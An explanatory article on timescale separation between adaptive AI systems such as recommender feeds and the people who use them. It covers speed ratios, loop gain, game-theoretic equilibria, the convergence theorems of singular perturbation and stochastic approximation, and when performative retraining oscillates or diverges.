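# Timescale separation between adaptive AI systems and the people adapting to them

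## What does it mean for an AI system and its users to adapt at different speeds?

Timescale separation is a large difference between the response times of two systems that influence each other. A response time is the time one side takes to get most of the way to its new settled behaviour after the other side changes. Physicists and engineers have long used the idea to treat the slow part of a machine as fixed while they work out what the fast part does. Researchers now apply it to AI systems that keep learning from their users, because the users are learning too. People who use such a system every day form habits around it, gain or lose skills and change their preferences, all of which changes the data the system learns from next. Predicting where the system and its users will end up is hard because both are changing at once. Assuming that one of them hardly changes makes the problem much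 easier, so most researchers do this, but they disagree about which one to hold fixed.

### A video feed and its viewer

In a feed of short videos, the ranking model and the viewer adapt to each other. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built for jobs like ranking such a feed. The system logs every click or like, and a program pairs each entry with the data that the ranking used at that moment. Training machines adjust the model on those pairs, and the adjusted parameters (the numbers that make up the model) go back to the servers that rank the next clips. The viewer changes too. A month of cooking clips may leave someone fond of them or tired of them, and in either case in the habit of opening the app at dinner.

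Co-adaptation means that a human and a machine each change in response to the other during use. Holter and El-Assady (2024), in *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*, call a system co-adaptive when both sides can learn. Their scheme has no category for a system in which nobody learns, because they assume that a person working on a task always learns something. They also concede that human learning is hard to model, and few studies are designed to measure it. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works on human-AI collaboration in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*. Seven showed mutual adaptation, and only 11 followed people beyond a single episode, which is too short to observe a habit forming.

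Suppose the feed changes permanently. The viewer's response time is how long their behaviour takes to move most of the way to its new pattern. The machine's response time is how long the ranking takes to move most of the way to its new state after a permanent change in the viewer. Engineers often set "most" at about 63%, which is convenient for processes that close a constant share of the remaining gap, but any fraction works if it is the same for both sides. The speed ratio, r, is the machine's response time divided by the viewer's. If a feed catches up in a day and its viewer's tastes take 100 days to settle, r is 0.01 and the machine is fast relative to the viewer. If engineers replace a model once a year and users get used to each version in a week, r is about 52 and the machine is slow relative to its users. Timescale separation means that r is much smaller or much larger than 1.

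The viewer's response has a direction and a strength as well as a speed. Loop gain, k, measures both: it is how much of a small change in the machine returns to it after the human has fully responded. It is positive when the response reinforces the change and negative when the response pushes back. Suppose a bug puts ten extra cooking clips into every hundred. The viewer responds fully, and the engineers then fix the bug and retrain the model, which means fitting it again on the data gathered while the earlier version was in use and deploying the result. If the new feed still carries four extra cooking clips because the viewer has acquired the taste, k is 0.4. If the viewer got sick of cooking and the new feed carries four fewer than before the bug, k is −0.4. With k at 0.4, the next round leaves 1.6 extra clips and the disturbance dies away, whereas with k at 1.2, the ten extra clips become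 twelve, then 14.4.

### Best responses and equilibria

Some of the literature on these loops uses terms from game theory, which a small game with invented numbers can introduce. The viewer can click on impulse or selectively, and the feed can show sensational clips or documentaries. Each cell lists the viewer's satisfaction first and the feed's score for watch time second.

| | Sensational clips | Documentaries |
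|---|---|---|
| Viewer clicks on impulse | 2, 3 | 4, 1 |
| Viewer clicks selectively | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

A best response is the action that is optimal for one side given what the other side is doing now. Selective clicking takes effort, so the viewer's best response to either kind of feed is to click on impulse, which yields 2 instead of 1 when the feed shows sensational clips and 4 instead of 3 when it shows documentaries. The feed's best response is to show sensational clips to an impulsive viewer and documentaries to a selective one. Both sides play a best response only in the top left cell, where the viewer clicks on impulse, the feed shows sensational clips, and the viewer gets 2. That cell is the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions from which neither side gains by changing alone.

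If selective clicking reliably brings documentaries, a viewer who anticipates the feed's response is choosing between 2 (impulse clicking, then sensational clips) and 3 (selective clicking, then documentaries), so selective clicking is better. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, the outcome when one side, the leader, chooses while taking into account how the other, the follower, will respond. It holds only if the leader sticks to its choice. A viewer who has been sent documentaries could lapse into impulse clicking and get 4, but only until the feed adapted and the viewer was back to 2.

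Leading suits the side that adapts more slowly. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) had 20 people use a mouse or touchscreen to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible while a program adjusted a hidden action of its own. When the program adapted at its slowest setting, people's actions were near the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest setting, they were near the Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader. The experimenters changed only the program's rate of adaptation and kept both sides' objectives the same.

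### Two opposite assumptions

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave its name to one branch of this research, which studies prediction when deploying a model changes the data it will be judged on. In the standard version, people react to the deployed model and the data settle into a pattern specific to that model. The next model then trains on the settled data. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data its deployment produces.

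All of this assumes that people finish responding before the model changes again, so the AI adapts more slowly than they do. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the formalism doesn't specify how long people take to respond. They expect the response to take hours for traffic that reacts to a navigation app, and possibly years for loan applicants who must work out how a bank's new model treats them. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) dropped this assumption after observing that most research on strategic users, people who alter what a model sees of them to get a better decision, relies on it.

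*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) also loosens this assumption by letting the population take time to adapt, so the data depend on where people were before the model arrived. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) adds that some groups get the information and resources to respond sooner than others, so one platform may not have a single r for all its users.

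Recommender systems are usually built on the reverse assumption, that the AI adapts while its users' tastes stay fixed, which makes the AI the faster of the two. Matrix factorisation, a classic method, represents ratings as a grid of users against items and fills in the missing ratings from the known ones. Using one grid for all time assumes that tastes don't change. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024) note in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* that many newer algorithms make the same assumption.

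The quasi-static approximation used in physics and engineering has two steps. It treats the slow side as frozen while the fast side settles, and then studies the slow side alone. A recommender built on fixed tastes uses only the first step. Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use both in *Stay or Stray*. In their model of a music service, the recommender updates at every interaction, while listeners become a little more likely to return after a good recommendation and a little less likely after a bad one. Their tastes stay fixed. The researchers solve for the best recommender at any given pair of visit rates, one for mainstream listeners and one for niche listeners, which leaves two equations for the visit rates alone. One sentence in the paper calls the visit rates the faster quantity, but this contradicts its formal assumption. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*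 (2026) also treats the machine as fast and human cognitive change as slow.

The two camps cannot both be right about the same behaviour on the same platform, since r cannot be both far above 1 and far below 1. If tastes take 100 days to settle and the feed adapts in one, treating tastes as fixed for a day is a good approximation, because they cover only about 1% of the distance in that time. A theorem about people who have fully responded does not apply to those tastes. It would apply if the operator left each version of the feed unchanged for a year, but no operator of a video feed does. Viewers' clicks, however, respond to a new row of clips within seconds. A feed that takes a day to adapt is very slow by comparison, so the theorem may be the right tool for studying clicks. It is a mistake to use a result about clicks in an argument about tastes.

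### Three things called speed

An engineer who calls a model fast may mean that it updates often, that each update is large, or that the effects of an update soon appear in the data. Response time depends on all three, and a model can be fast in one of these ways without being fast in the others.

ByteDance's system, for example, sends fresh embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent particular users, clips and other categories, to the live servers about once a minute. The dense weights, which make up the rest of the neural network, train on the same stream but reach the servers once a day. Liu and colleagues tolerate the delay because they saw no conspicuous loss from it and because dense weights "move much slower", even when trained continuously.

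Later figures show how much engineering goes into update frequency alone. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, found that more than a tenth of the embedding parameters in a ByteDance production system change within ten minutes. Copying a tenth of a 200-terabyte table across a fast data-centre link takes over 26 minutes, so the live copy is always behind. Their design trains on the serving machines and cuts the delay to under a second. The share of parameters that changed includes changes of any size, so it doesn't measure how much the recommendations changed.

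A system that updates more often can still adapt more slowly. If a feed updates every minute, and each update closes one ten-thousandth of the remaining gap between what it shows and what would now suit the viewer, it needs about 10,000 updates, or almost seven days, to close 63% of the gap. A feed that updates once a day but closes half of the remaining gap each time closes 75% of it in two days. The first feed updates 1,440 times as often, but it takes more than three times as long to close a smaller share of the gap.

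A model that learns from purchases also cannot respond to a change in buying before the purchases arrive, however often it updates. A shopper may see an item today and buy it several days later, and Liu and colleagues had to add disk storage to hold the records until such purchases arrived.

The usual tests of update frequency don't measure how people respond to the model being tested. Liu and colleagues replayed a week of logged advertising clicks, training on the first five days and streaming the last two. Updating every half hour instead of every five hours raised the model's average score, which measures how well it tells clicks from non-clicks, from 79.66 to 79.80. The people in the log had already clicked, so they could not react to the model. The experiment therefore measures only how well a model follows people who change independently of it.

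### One person, several speeds

The viewer of the feed has no single response time either. Set against a feed that catches up in one day, and with invented figures for everything except the rough size of the one for skill, the differences look like this:

| What changes in the viewer | Response time | r | The feed is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on a new row of clips | 10 seconds | about 8,600 | slow |
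| Spotting which clips are really adverts | 1 day | 1 | neither |
| Opening the app at bedtime | 30 days | 0.03 | fast |
| Cooking without a video | 60 days | 0.02 | fast |
| A taste for cooking clips | 100 days | 0.01 | fast |

The second row is the awkward one. With r near 1 an analyst can freeze neither side, and has to follow both.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the figure for skill, citing studies that imply half-lives of weeks to months for cognitive skills that people stop using. A half-life of six weeks corresponds to a response time of about 60 days. The paper's model gives each person two speeds: how often they switch between working alone and working with AI, and how fast their unaided skill rises with practice or decays without it. When people switch often relative to how fast their skills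 change, their skills stay similar, and the whole population locks in to heavy AI use more firmly. When they switch rarely, the lock-in weakens, but the population can split into highly skilled independent workers and others who depend on AI. The AI does not learn in this model, so these effects come only from the two human speeds.

An AI system can also adapt at several speeds. *Beyond Item IDs* (2026) describes a short-video platform with billions of users where one component processes the viewer's latest interactions in real time and another separately processes a history of thousands of interactions. Such a feed may respond to a passing mood within the session but take much longer to register a lasting change of taste.

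### Four questions for a real loop

This suggests four questions about any real feedback loop between an AI system and its users: which side adapts faster, in what respect, by how much, and whether the users' response reinforces or counteracts the system's change.

Drivers who use a navigation app settle into new routes within hours. If the company refits its model once a week, the drivers adapt their routes perhaps 50 times faster than the model adapts to them. If the app revises its forecasts every few minutes, it adapts faster than the drivers. In both cases, the drivers' response works against the forecast, because drivers who flock to the fastest road make it slow.

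The bank case is more complicated. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two responses to a model of default risk. Applicants whom the model rates as risky may get higher interest rates, which make them more likely to default and so reinforce the rating. Applicants also learn, over what may be years, to adjust the financial details the model uses. Those details then become less informative, and a retrained model should rely on them less. One loan model can therefore have two feedback loops that run at different speeds, one reinforcing and one counteracting, so their loop gains have opposite signs.

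The strength of people's response matters as well as its sign. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall that retraining settles down when the model's error measure is well behaved and people respond weakly enough. They also repeat a small example of what can happen otherwise, which can be read as a forecast of road congestion between 0 and 1. If the forecast is above one half, everyone stays away and the true value is 0; otherwise, everyone comes and the true value is 1. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever, even though drivers respond fully before each change to the model.

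## Why does a large gap in speed make the outcome predictable?

When the gap in speed is large, the fast side has always nearly finished responding to the slow side, so anyone who knows what the slow side is doing can work out what the fast side is doing. Predicting the outcome then requires predicting only the slow side. If a single number describes the slow side, that number cannot cycle, because its rate of change depends only on its own current value. It either approaches a resting point or grows or falls without limit.

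In the quasi-static approximation, we find where the fast variable settles for each fixed value of the slow one, then substitute that settled value into the slow variable's equation. The resulting equation contains only the slow variable.

### The recipe applied to two equations

This made-up example is small enough to check by hand. Let m be the number of extra cooking clips a feed shows compared with its usual mix, and let h be how much more than usual a viewer clicks on cooking clips. A prime marks a rate of change.

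T_h h′ = −h + a m

T_m m′ = −m + b h

The −h and −m terms pull each quantity back to its usual level, and T_h and T_m are the two response times. The number a is how strongly the viewer responds to the feed, and b is how strongly the feed responds to the viewer. One extra clip eventually moves the viewer by a, which eventually moves the feed by ab, so the loop gain k is ab. Suppose the viewer tires of cooking clips to the same extent that the feed adds them (a = −1) and the feed follows the viewer's clicks (b = 1), so k is −1. If the viewer's response time is one day, the feed's response time in days equals the speed ratio r.

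Suppose r is 100 and a bug adds ten cooking clips. With m frozen at 10, the viewer's equation becomes h′ = −h − 10, and h settles at −10 within a few days. More generally, h settles at −m. Substituting −m for h in the feed's equation gives r m′ = −2m, so the surplus should decay at a rate of 2/r, or 2% a day, and halve about every 35 days. For a loop gain of k, the same steps give a decay rate of (1 − k)/r. A reinforcing viewer therefore slows the feed's return to normal, and a loop gain above 1 makes the surplus grow.

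The two equations also have an exact solution, which shows how accurate the prediction is. This solution combines a slow decay and a fast one, and the two decay rates are the roots of x² − (1 + 1/r)x + 2/r = 0.

| r | Predicted slow rate, per day | Exact slow rate | Exact fast rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.0202 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.230 | 0.870 |
| 6 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 2 | none | none |

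At r = 100 the surplus decays about 1% faster than predicted. At r = 10 it decays 15% faster, which may still be good enough for a rough forecast, and at r = 6, 50% faster. By then the fast rate has fallen close to the slow rate, and the two become equal at an r of about 5.8.

At r = 1, the approximation predicts the wrong kind of behavior. The eigenvalues, the numbers that determine how a linear system grows or decays, are −1 ± i, and the imaginary part means that the system oscillates as it decays. The surplus of ten clips disappears after 1.6 days, becomes a shortage of about 0.7 clips by day 2.4, and then fades. The reduced equation can't produce a shortage because a quantity that decays in proportion to its own size never crosses zero.

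Ringing occurs in this example when r is between about 0.17 and 5.8. Below that range the feed is the fast side, and the recipe works with the roles swapped. It gives a predicted rate of 2 per day for the viewer's behaviour to return to normal, and the exact rate at r = 0.01 is 2.02.

Stronger feedback requires a wider gap in speed. When the speed ratio r is large, the predicted rate is off by a fraction of roughly |k|/r, where k is the loop gain, so a loop gain of −5 requires an r of about 500 to keep the error at 1%. In this model, the surplus decays at every speed ratio if k is below 1, though a delay in the loop or retraining in large jumps can change that.

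### Two theorems behind the recipe

The Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov justified the recipe for differential equations in 1952. His theorem is part of singular perturbation theory, which studies systems where a small number, ε, multiplies the fast variable's rate of change. In the example, ε is 1/r if one measures time in units of the feed's response time. Setting ε to zero removes the rate of change from the fast variable's differential equation, leaving an algebraic equation whose solution is the settled value. Tikhonov proved that as ε shrinks, the true solution approaches the solution of the reduced equation, except during a short opening phase. *On Tykhonov's theorem for convergence* (1998) explains that during this phase the fast variable moves quickly while the slow one stays close to where it started.

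Bockmayr (2014), in *Singular perturbation theory*, lists what the theorem requires. For each frozen value of the slow variable, the fast variable must have exactly one settled value, which varies smoothly with the slow variable and is stable. The fast variable must start close enough to that value to end up there. The reduced equation must also have a solution over the period of interest.

According to *A coordinate-independent version of Hoppensteadt's convergence theorem* (2016), the guarantee covers a fixed, finite period and does not in general extend to all later times. The standard counterexample involves the van der Pol equation, a model of an oscillating circuit. Errors could build up when the slow motion repeats itself. A prediction that gets the length of a cycle wrong by 1% is half a cycle out after 50 cycles. Hoppensteadt's extension covers all later times, but it also requires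 the reduced system to be stable.

Learning algorithms take a step after each batch of data, in a direction that is right only on average, rather than following smooth equations. Stochastic approximation is the theory of such noisy steps, and *Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (Borkar, 1997) extended it to two learners whose steps depend on each other. The theorem has three conditions on step sizes. Each learner's steps must add up to infinity, since otherwise it could stop short of the point it is converging to. The squares of the steps must add up to a finite number, so that the effect of the noise dies away. Finally, the slow learner's step divided by the fast learner's step must tend to zero.

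For instance, the fast learner's step at update n could be 1/n^0.6 and the slow learner's could be 1/n. The fast learner's steps are then 16 times as large after a thousand updates and 250 times as large after a million. Borkar's theorem requires this gap to widen forever, which is a much stronger assumption than a fixed gap of 16 or 250.

Under these conditions, if the fast learner settles properly for every frozen value of the slow one, the fast learner's distance from its settled value shrinks to zero with probability 1, and the slow learner ends up following the reduced equation. The original theorem also assumed that both learners' values stay bounded. Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, derived this boundedness from stability conditions instead. For linear systems, the conditions are that the fast side is stable when the slow side is frozen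 and that the slow side is stable after the substitution. In the cooking example, the viewer has to settle when the feed stands still, and the loop gain has to be below 1. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the convergence result to noise that is correlated over time, which matters for user data because one evening's clicks resemble the previous evening's.

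A large gap in speed can make a system stable as well as easier to analyse. Vidyasagar gives the example of actor-critic learning, in which one part of a program, the critic, estimates how well the current behaviour works, and another, the actor, changes that behaviour. The combined system is not stable if both parts learn at the same speed, but it is if the critic learns fast enough.

### A fast side that never settles

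Both theorems assume that when the slow side is held fixed at any value, the fast side settles at one stable point, and that this point varies smoothly as the value changes. This condition is easy to forget because it doesn't depend on speed. A platform might update a thousand times faster than its users change and still violate it.

The simplest violation is a purely opposed game, in which the human gains exactly what the machine loses. Suppose that the human's gain is h times m, and that each side keeps moving its action in the direction that improves its own result:

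h′ = m

r m′ = −h

Neither side has its own response time here, so r can only mean how many times more slowly the machine moves than the human for a given incentive. If the machine is held at m = 1, the human's action grows by 1 per unit of time forever, so it has no settled value to substitute. If both sides move, they circle the point where both actions are zero, and h² + r m² stays constant. Each cycle takes 2π√r units of time, which is about 6.3 at r = 1 and 63 at r = 100. Changing r changes the length and shape of the cycle, but the cycle continues at every ratio.

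Changing the details of the game does not reliably stop this. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that such dynamics are still recurrent, meaning they keep returning close to where they started, when the payoffs rise and fall periodically. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends the analysis to players who control their actions only indirectly, through the parameters of a function such as a neural network.

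A large gap does remove the cycle if the fast side has some tendency to settle by itself. Suppose that extreme actions take effort for the human, so that h′ = −c h + m. With the machine frozen, h now settles at m/c, and the reduced equation, r m′ = −m/c, predicts a steady decay. If the tendency to settle is weak, the gap must be very large. When c is 0.1, for example, the two sides still swing around each other unless r is above 400. Boredom, effort and the number of hours in a day probably give most human behaviour some tendency to settle, so the pure cycle is an extreme case. But that tendency has to be strong relative to the feedback before an analyst can rely on the reduced equation.

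In *Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games*, Leslie and Collins (2003) studied players who learn at different speeds in repeated games. One example is matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. They demonstrated that their learners converge in every two-player game of pure opposition, so opposed interests alone do not prevent convergence. Convergence also depends on the learning rule. Each player in their study moves towards a smooth best response, which mostly picks the better option but keeps some randomness. Against an opponent whose strategy is fixed, there is only one such response.

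Leslie and Collins also extended Borkar's theorem to any number of speeds, which resolves a game where earlier learning rules had failed. In the three-player version of matching pennies, the first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. Players who learn at the same speed can circle forever. When the first player is the slowest and the third is the fastest, a lean towards heads by the first makes the third settle on mostly tails. The second follows the third, which pulls the first back towards an even mix. Applying the recipe twice reduces the three players' learning to one equation with one resting point. Any other ordering of the speeds also works.

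The extension fails when the fast players' behavior can settle in more than one way. Leslie and Collins gave this as the reason they could not prove convergence for games in which three or more players share the same reward. Suppose two fast players need to be on the same messaging app and either of two apps will do. Whatever the slow player does, the fast players may end up on either app, depending on history, so there is no single value to substitute.

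The congestion forecast that alternates between 0 and 1 violates the condition in another way. Drivers have exactly one settled response to each forecast, but that response jumps when the forecast crosses one half. A slowly adjusting forecast would drift towards one half from either side, but the reduced equation has no equilibrium there.

### How large does the gap have to be?

Theorems about a speed gap that tends to infinity don't establish how large the gap must be in a real system. In *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, Fiez and Ratliff (2020) gave a finite figure for a class of two-player games with opposed interests. They studied gradient descent-ascent, in which each player repeatedly adjusts its actions in the direction that improves its own score. Earlier researchers had mostly analysed players with equal learning rates, or a fast player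 who nearly finishes adapting between the slow player's updates. Fiez and Ratliff analysed the cases in between, where the fast player's learning rate is a finite multiple, τ, of the slow player's.

Fiez and Ratliff proved that a well-behaved resting point is stable at every speed ratio τ above some finite threshold if and only if it is a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium with the slow player as leader. "Strict" and "local" mean that small departures make the player who departs worse off. A strict local Nash equilibrium is stable at every τ. At equal speeds, the players can also get stuck at resting points that are neither kind of equilibrium, but Fiez and Ratliff proved that these become unstable once τ passes another finite threshold. When the gap in speed is wide enough, the only well-behaved resting points that remain stable are therefore strict local Stackelberg equilibria.

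In one of their examples, the slow player's own incentives push it away from the equilibrium with a strength of 1, while the fast player's incentives pull it back with a strength of one half, multiplied by τ. The equilibrium is stable only when τ/2 exceeds 1, so the threshold is τ = 2. It is unstable when the players learn at equal speeds, but stable when the fast player learns three times as fast as the slow one. In the purely opposed game, neither player's own incentives push or pull it, so the net pull is zero at every τ and the same condition is never met.

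These thresholds have limited use for a feed or a chatbot. Fiez and Ratliff derive τ from the curvature of the players' shared objective, which an engineer can calculate for two neural networks but not for a person. The theorems describe behaviour near a resting point, and only in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. A stable system may also be far from its quasi-static prediction. The cooking example is stable at every speed ratio, yet at r = 10 the predicted rate is 13% below the true one.

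Unequal speeds also change the path that learners take, so two pairs of learners that start in the same place may end at different equilibria, as *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019) describes. In *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021), the convergence theorem allows for a gap between the players, but only under a condition. The players face a situation that changes with their own moves, and each learns quickly about the opponent and slowly about the value of each situation. The proof requires the discount factor, the weight players give to future rewards, to be smaller than the product of the ratios of their step sizes, so more unequal players must give future rewards less weight for the proof to hold.

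Chasnov (2024), in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, applies this mathematics to people, using different learning speeds as one way to model humans who cannot process all the available information. The theorems don't establish whether a given person follows anything like a gradient, which has to be tested by experiment.

### What remains when the steps do not shrink

A learner whose steps shrink as Borkar's theorem requires adapts more slowly the longer it runs. If it closes 1/n of the remaining gap at its nth update, then after a year of regular updates it needs another 1.7 years to close 63% of any new gap, and after ten years another 17. Shrinking steps suit an algorithm that is looking for one fixed answer, but they make a feed too slow to follow a change of taste, so systems that must keep tracking their users use steps that stay roughly constant. There is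 also no reason to think that people's steps shrink on schedule, although the music recommender model of Shashidhar and colleagues assumes that they do.

With constant steps the learners never settle, because each new batch of data moves them again. Kwon, Dotson and colleagues (2024) showed in *Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation* that, when the equations are linear, the effect of the starting point fades exponentially fast and the learners' values then keep fluctuating within a stationary distribution, meaning one that does not change over time. The spread of each learner's values depends on its own step size. Their average is slightly off the true equilibrium, and for the slow learner this bias grows with the *fast* learner's step size, because the fast learner's remaining errors act on the slow one as noise that does not average out. Small steps by the slow learner are therefore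 not enough to make it accurate.

Nonlinear systems have larger errors than linear ones. *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes* (Lamouri, Baudry and Gast, 2026) proves that the mean squared error of both learners eventually falls to the order of α + β²/α², where α is the fast step and β the slow one. If α is 0.01 and β is 0.001, a tenfold gap, the total is 0.02, leaving out constants that depend on the system. Each term contributes half. Cutting β to 0.0001 widens the gap to a hundredfold and reduces the total to 0.0101. Cutting β further barely reduces the total, because the fast learner's jitter now makes up nearly all of the error. In a linear system with the hundredfold gap, the slow learner's error would be about 0.0002.

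Cutting the fast step as well would reduce the jitter, but it would also narrow the gap unless the slow step shrank even more, and both learners would then take longer to respond to anything new. Kwon and colleagues show that averaging the values over time, and combining runs with different step sizes, removes much of the error in the linear case. This is more useful for calculating an equilibrium than for helping the users of a live system, because they respond to the current model and not to its average over the past year.

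The pair is still guaranteed to get close to the predicted outcome quickly and stay near it on average, but only under certain conditions. The fast side must settle whenever the slow side is held fixed, whatever its value. The reduced equation must have a stable resting point, and the rules by which the two sides respond must stay the same. If the catalogue changes or a new group of users arrives, the resting point moves, and the prediction is useful only if the slow side can reach the new resting point before it moves again.

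## When does losing the gap cause oscillation or instability?

Whether losing the gap causes oscillation or instability depends mostly on the sign of the loop gain, k. When people push back against the machine (k below 0), similar response times make the loop oscillate, and an extra delay or an oversized update can make the swings grow. When people reinforce the machine, the speed ratio matters much less, because a disturbance dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1, whichever side is faster.

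### Pushback makes the loop ring

The cooking feed and its viewer ring, meaning that they overshoot and swing back, when

(r − 1)² < −4kr

The left side is never negative, so a positive k rules out ringing. For k = −1, ringing occurs in the range already found, 0.17 to 5.8. The range is wider for k = −4 (0.06 to about 18) and narrower for k = −0.1 (0.54 to 1.9). So a feed that adapts ten times as slowly as its viewer returns smoothly to normal if the pushback is mild, but overshoots if it is strong.

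The overshoot happens because each side responds to what the other was doing a little earlier. After the feed removes the extra cooking clips, the viewer is still sick of them and skips the few that remain, so the feed removes even more. A person and a neural interface that both correct the same error can overshoot in the same way.

In this model the swings always die out. Suppose both sides have a response time of one day and k is −4. A surplus of ten clips becomes a shortage of 2.3 after about 1.3 days, then, a day and a half later, a surplus of 0.5. With stronger pushback, the swings shrink less from one to the next. At k = −100, each one is 73% as large as the one before.

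### A third lag can make the swings grow

Real loops have more than two slow parts, such as the wait for purchases to show up in the data. Suppose the loop has three lags in a row, with response times T₁, T₂ and T₃: the viewer, the data collection and the feed. Routh's criterion, a standard stability test in control engineering, shows that the loop settles only if the size of the negative loop gain is below

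(T₁ + T₂ + T₃)(1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + 1/T₃) − 1

| Response times, in days | Pushback at which swings stop dying out |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 8 |
| 1, 1, 10 | 24 |
| 1, 1, 100 | 204 |

With three equal lags of one day and k = −8, the feed oscillates forever with a period of 3.6 days. At k = −10, each oscillation is about 30% larger than the last. A wide gap in speed does protect this loop from instability. The three lags are interchangeable in the formula, so a slow viewer protects the loop as well as a slow feed does.

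A pure delay, where nothing happens for a while and then the whole signal arrives, is more dangerous than a gradual lag. Suppose a machine has one gradual lag, and people respond to it instantly but use out-of-date information. If the delay equals the machine's response time, the loop is stable only if pushback is below 2.3. If the delay is a hundredth of the response time, the limit is about 158. When pushback is below 1, the loop is stable with any combination of such lags and delays.

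### Reinforcement runs away at any speed

When k is above 1, one of the two eigenvalues is positive at any speed ratio, so the disturbance grows. Slowing the machine slows the growth but does not stop it. If k is 1.2 and the viewer's response time is one day, the surplus eventually doubles about every 7 days at r = 1, every 39 days at r = 10 and every 351 days at r = 100.

A year's delay may be useful, because somebody might spot the problem in time. But runaway reinforcement is harder to spot than oscillation, because the predictions seem to improve as the feed shows more cooking and the viewer clicks on more of it. The growth stops when it hits a limit outside the two equations, such as a feed that shows only cooking.

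### Retraining in jumps

Operators often retrain models in rounds. If users respond fully between rounds, the model is the slow side by a wide margin. The quasi-static approximation still doesn't guarantee stability, because it assumes that the slow side moves gradually, and a retrained model can move all the way to its new optimum in one step.

Let m be the feed's distance from its stable point. After the users have responded, the best model for the new data is at km. If the operator moves the feed a fraction s of the way there, the new distance is

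m + s(km − m) = [1 − s(1 − k)] m

The following figures are worked out here for an invented feed with k = −3 and a surplus of ten clips.

| s | Error multiplied by | Surplus after one, two and three retrainings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −30, 90, −270 | diverges |
| 0.5 | −1 | −10, 10, −10 | flips forever |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −6, 3.6, −2.2 | swings die out |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | settles at once |

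A real feed can't be 270 clips short out of a hundred, so in the first row it would end up alternating between no cooking clips and only cooking clips.

Smaller steps fix this, but they don't stabilize reinforcement. With k = 1.2, the multiplier is 1 + 0.2s, which is above 1 for every positive s.

Slow users have the same effect as small steps. Suppose the operator always takes full steps, but users cover only a fraction q of the distance to their settled response before the next retraining. The multiplier is then 1 − q(1 − k), the same formula with q in place of s. With k = −3, the loop settles at once if users get a quarter of the way, but diverges if they respond fully. Waiting for users to settle before retraining can therefore make a stable loop unstable.

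### The convergence theorem and its margin

The main theorem in *Performative Prediction* extends this reasoning to models with many parameters. Retraining converges to a single stable point if the sensitivity, ε, is below γ/β. Sensitivity is the most the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. Curvature, γ, is how sharply the model's error rises on either side of the best fit. Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the error can change as the data or the parameters change.

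The proof follows one round of retraining. If the model moves by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the error at the old best fit by at most βε. Because the error curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the new best fit lies at most βε/γ away. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most βε/γ. If βε/γ is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance at least a thousandfold.

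βε/γ is an upper bound on |k|. Because the bound doesn't depend on the sign of k, the theorem applies equally to pushback and reinforcement. The theorem also assumes that the operator moves the whole way each time (s = 1).

Perdomo and his colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any of the three conditions is missing. In their example without curvature, the model is a number between −1 and 1, the outcome is a small positive multiple of it, and the error is proportional to the product of the two. The error is lowest at −1 when the outcome is positive and at 1 when it is negative, so retraining jumps between the two extremes forever, however weak the model's influence is.

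A stable point often exists even when retraining cannot reach it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace this back to economists of the 1950s, who asked whether a published forecast could still come true. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true when published. On a plot of outcome against forecast, an unbroken curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge must cross the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes. But if the curve falls through the diagonal with a slope steeper than −1, full retraining moves the forecast away from that point.

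A loop that fails the theorem's condition may still be stable. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scores 18,357 people from a real credit dataset. Applicants could alter three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, and ε set the size of the changes. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when it was large. The condition held only at the smallest value, 0.01, but Brown and colleagues ran a version of the same simulation in which retraining still converged at an ε of 25. Both simulations used a formula for the applicants' responses, so neither measures how strongly real applicants react to a bank's model.

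### People who respond late or in groups

The theorem assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first. Brown and colleagues let the data depend on the previous data as well, and their condition for convergence is stricter. When smoothness equals curvature, ε must be below 1/2, whereas the original theorem only requires it to be below 1.

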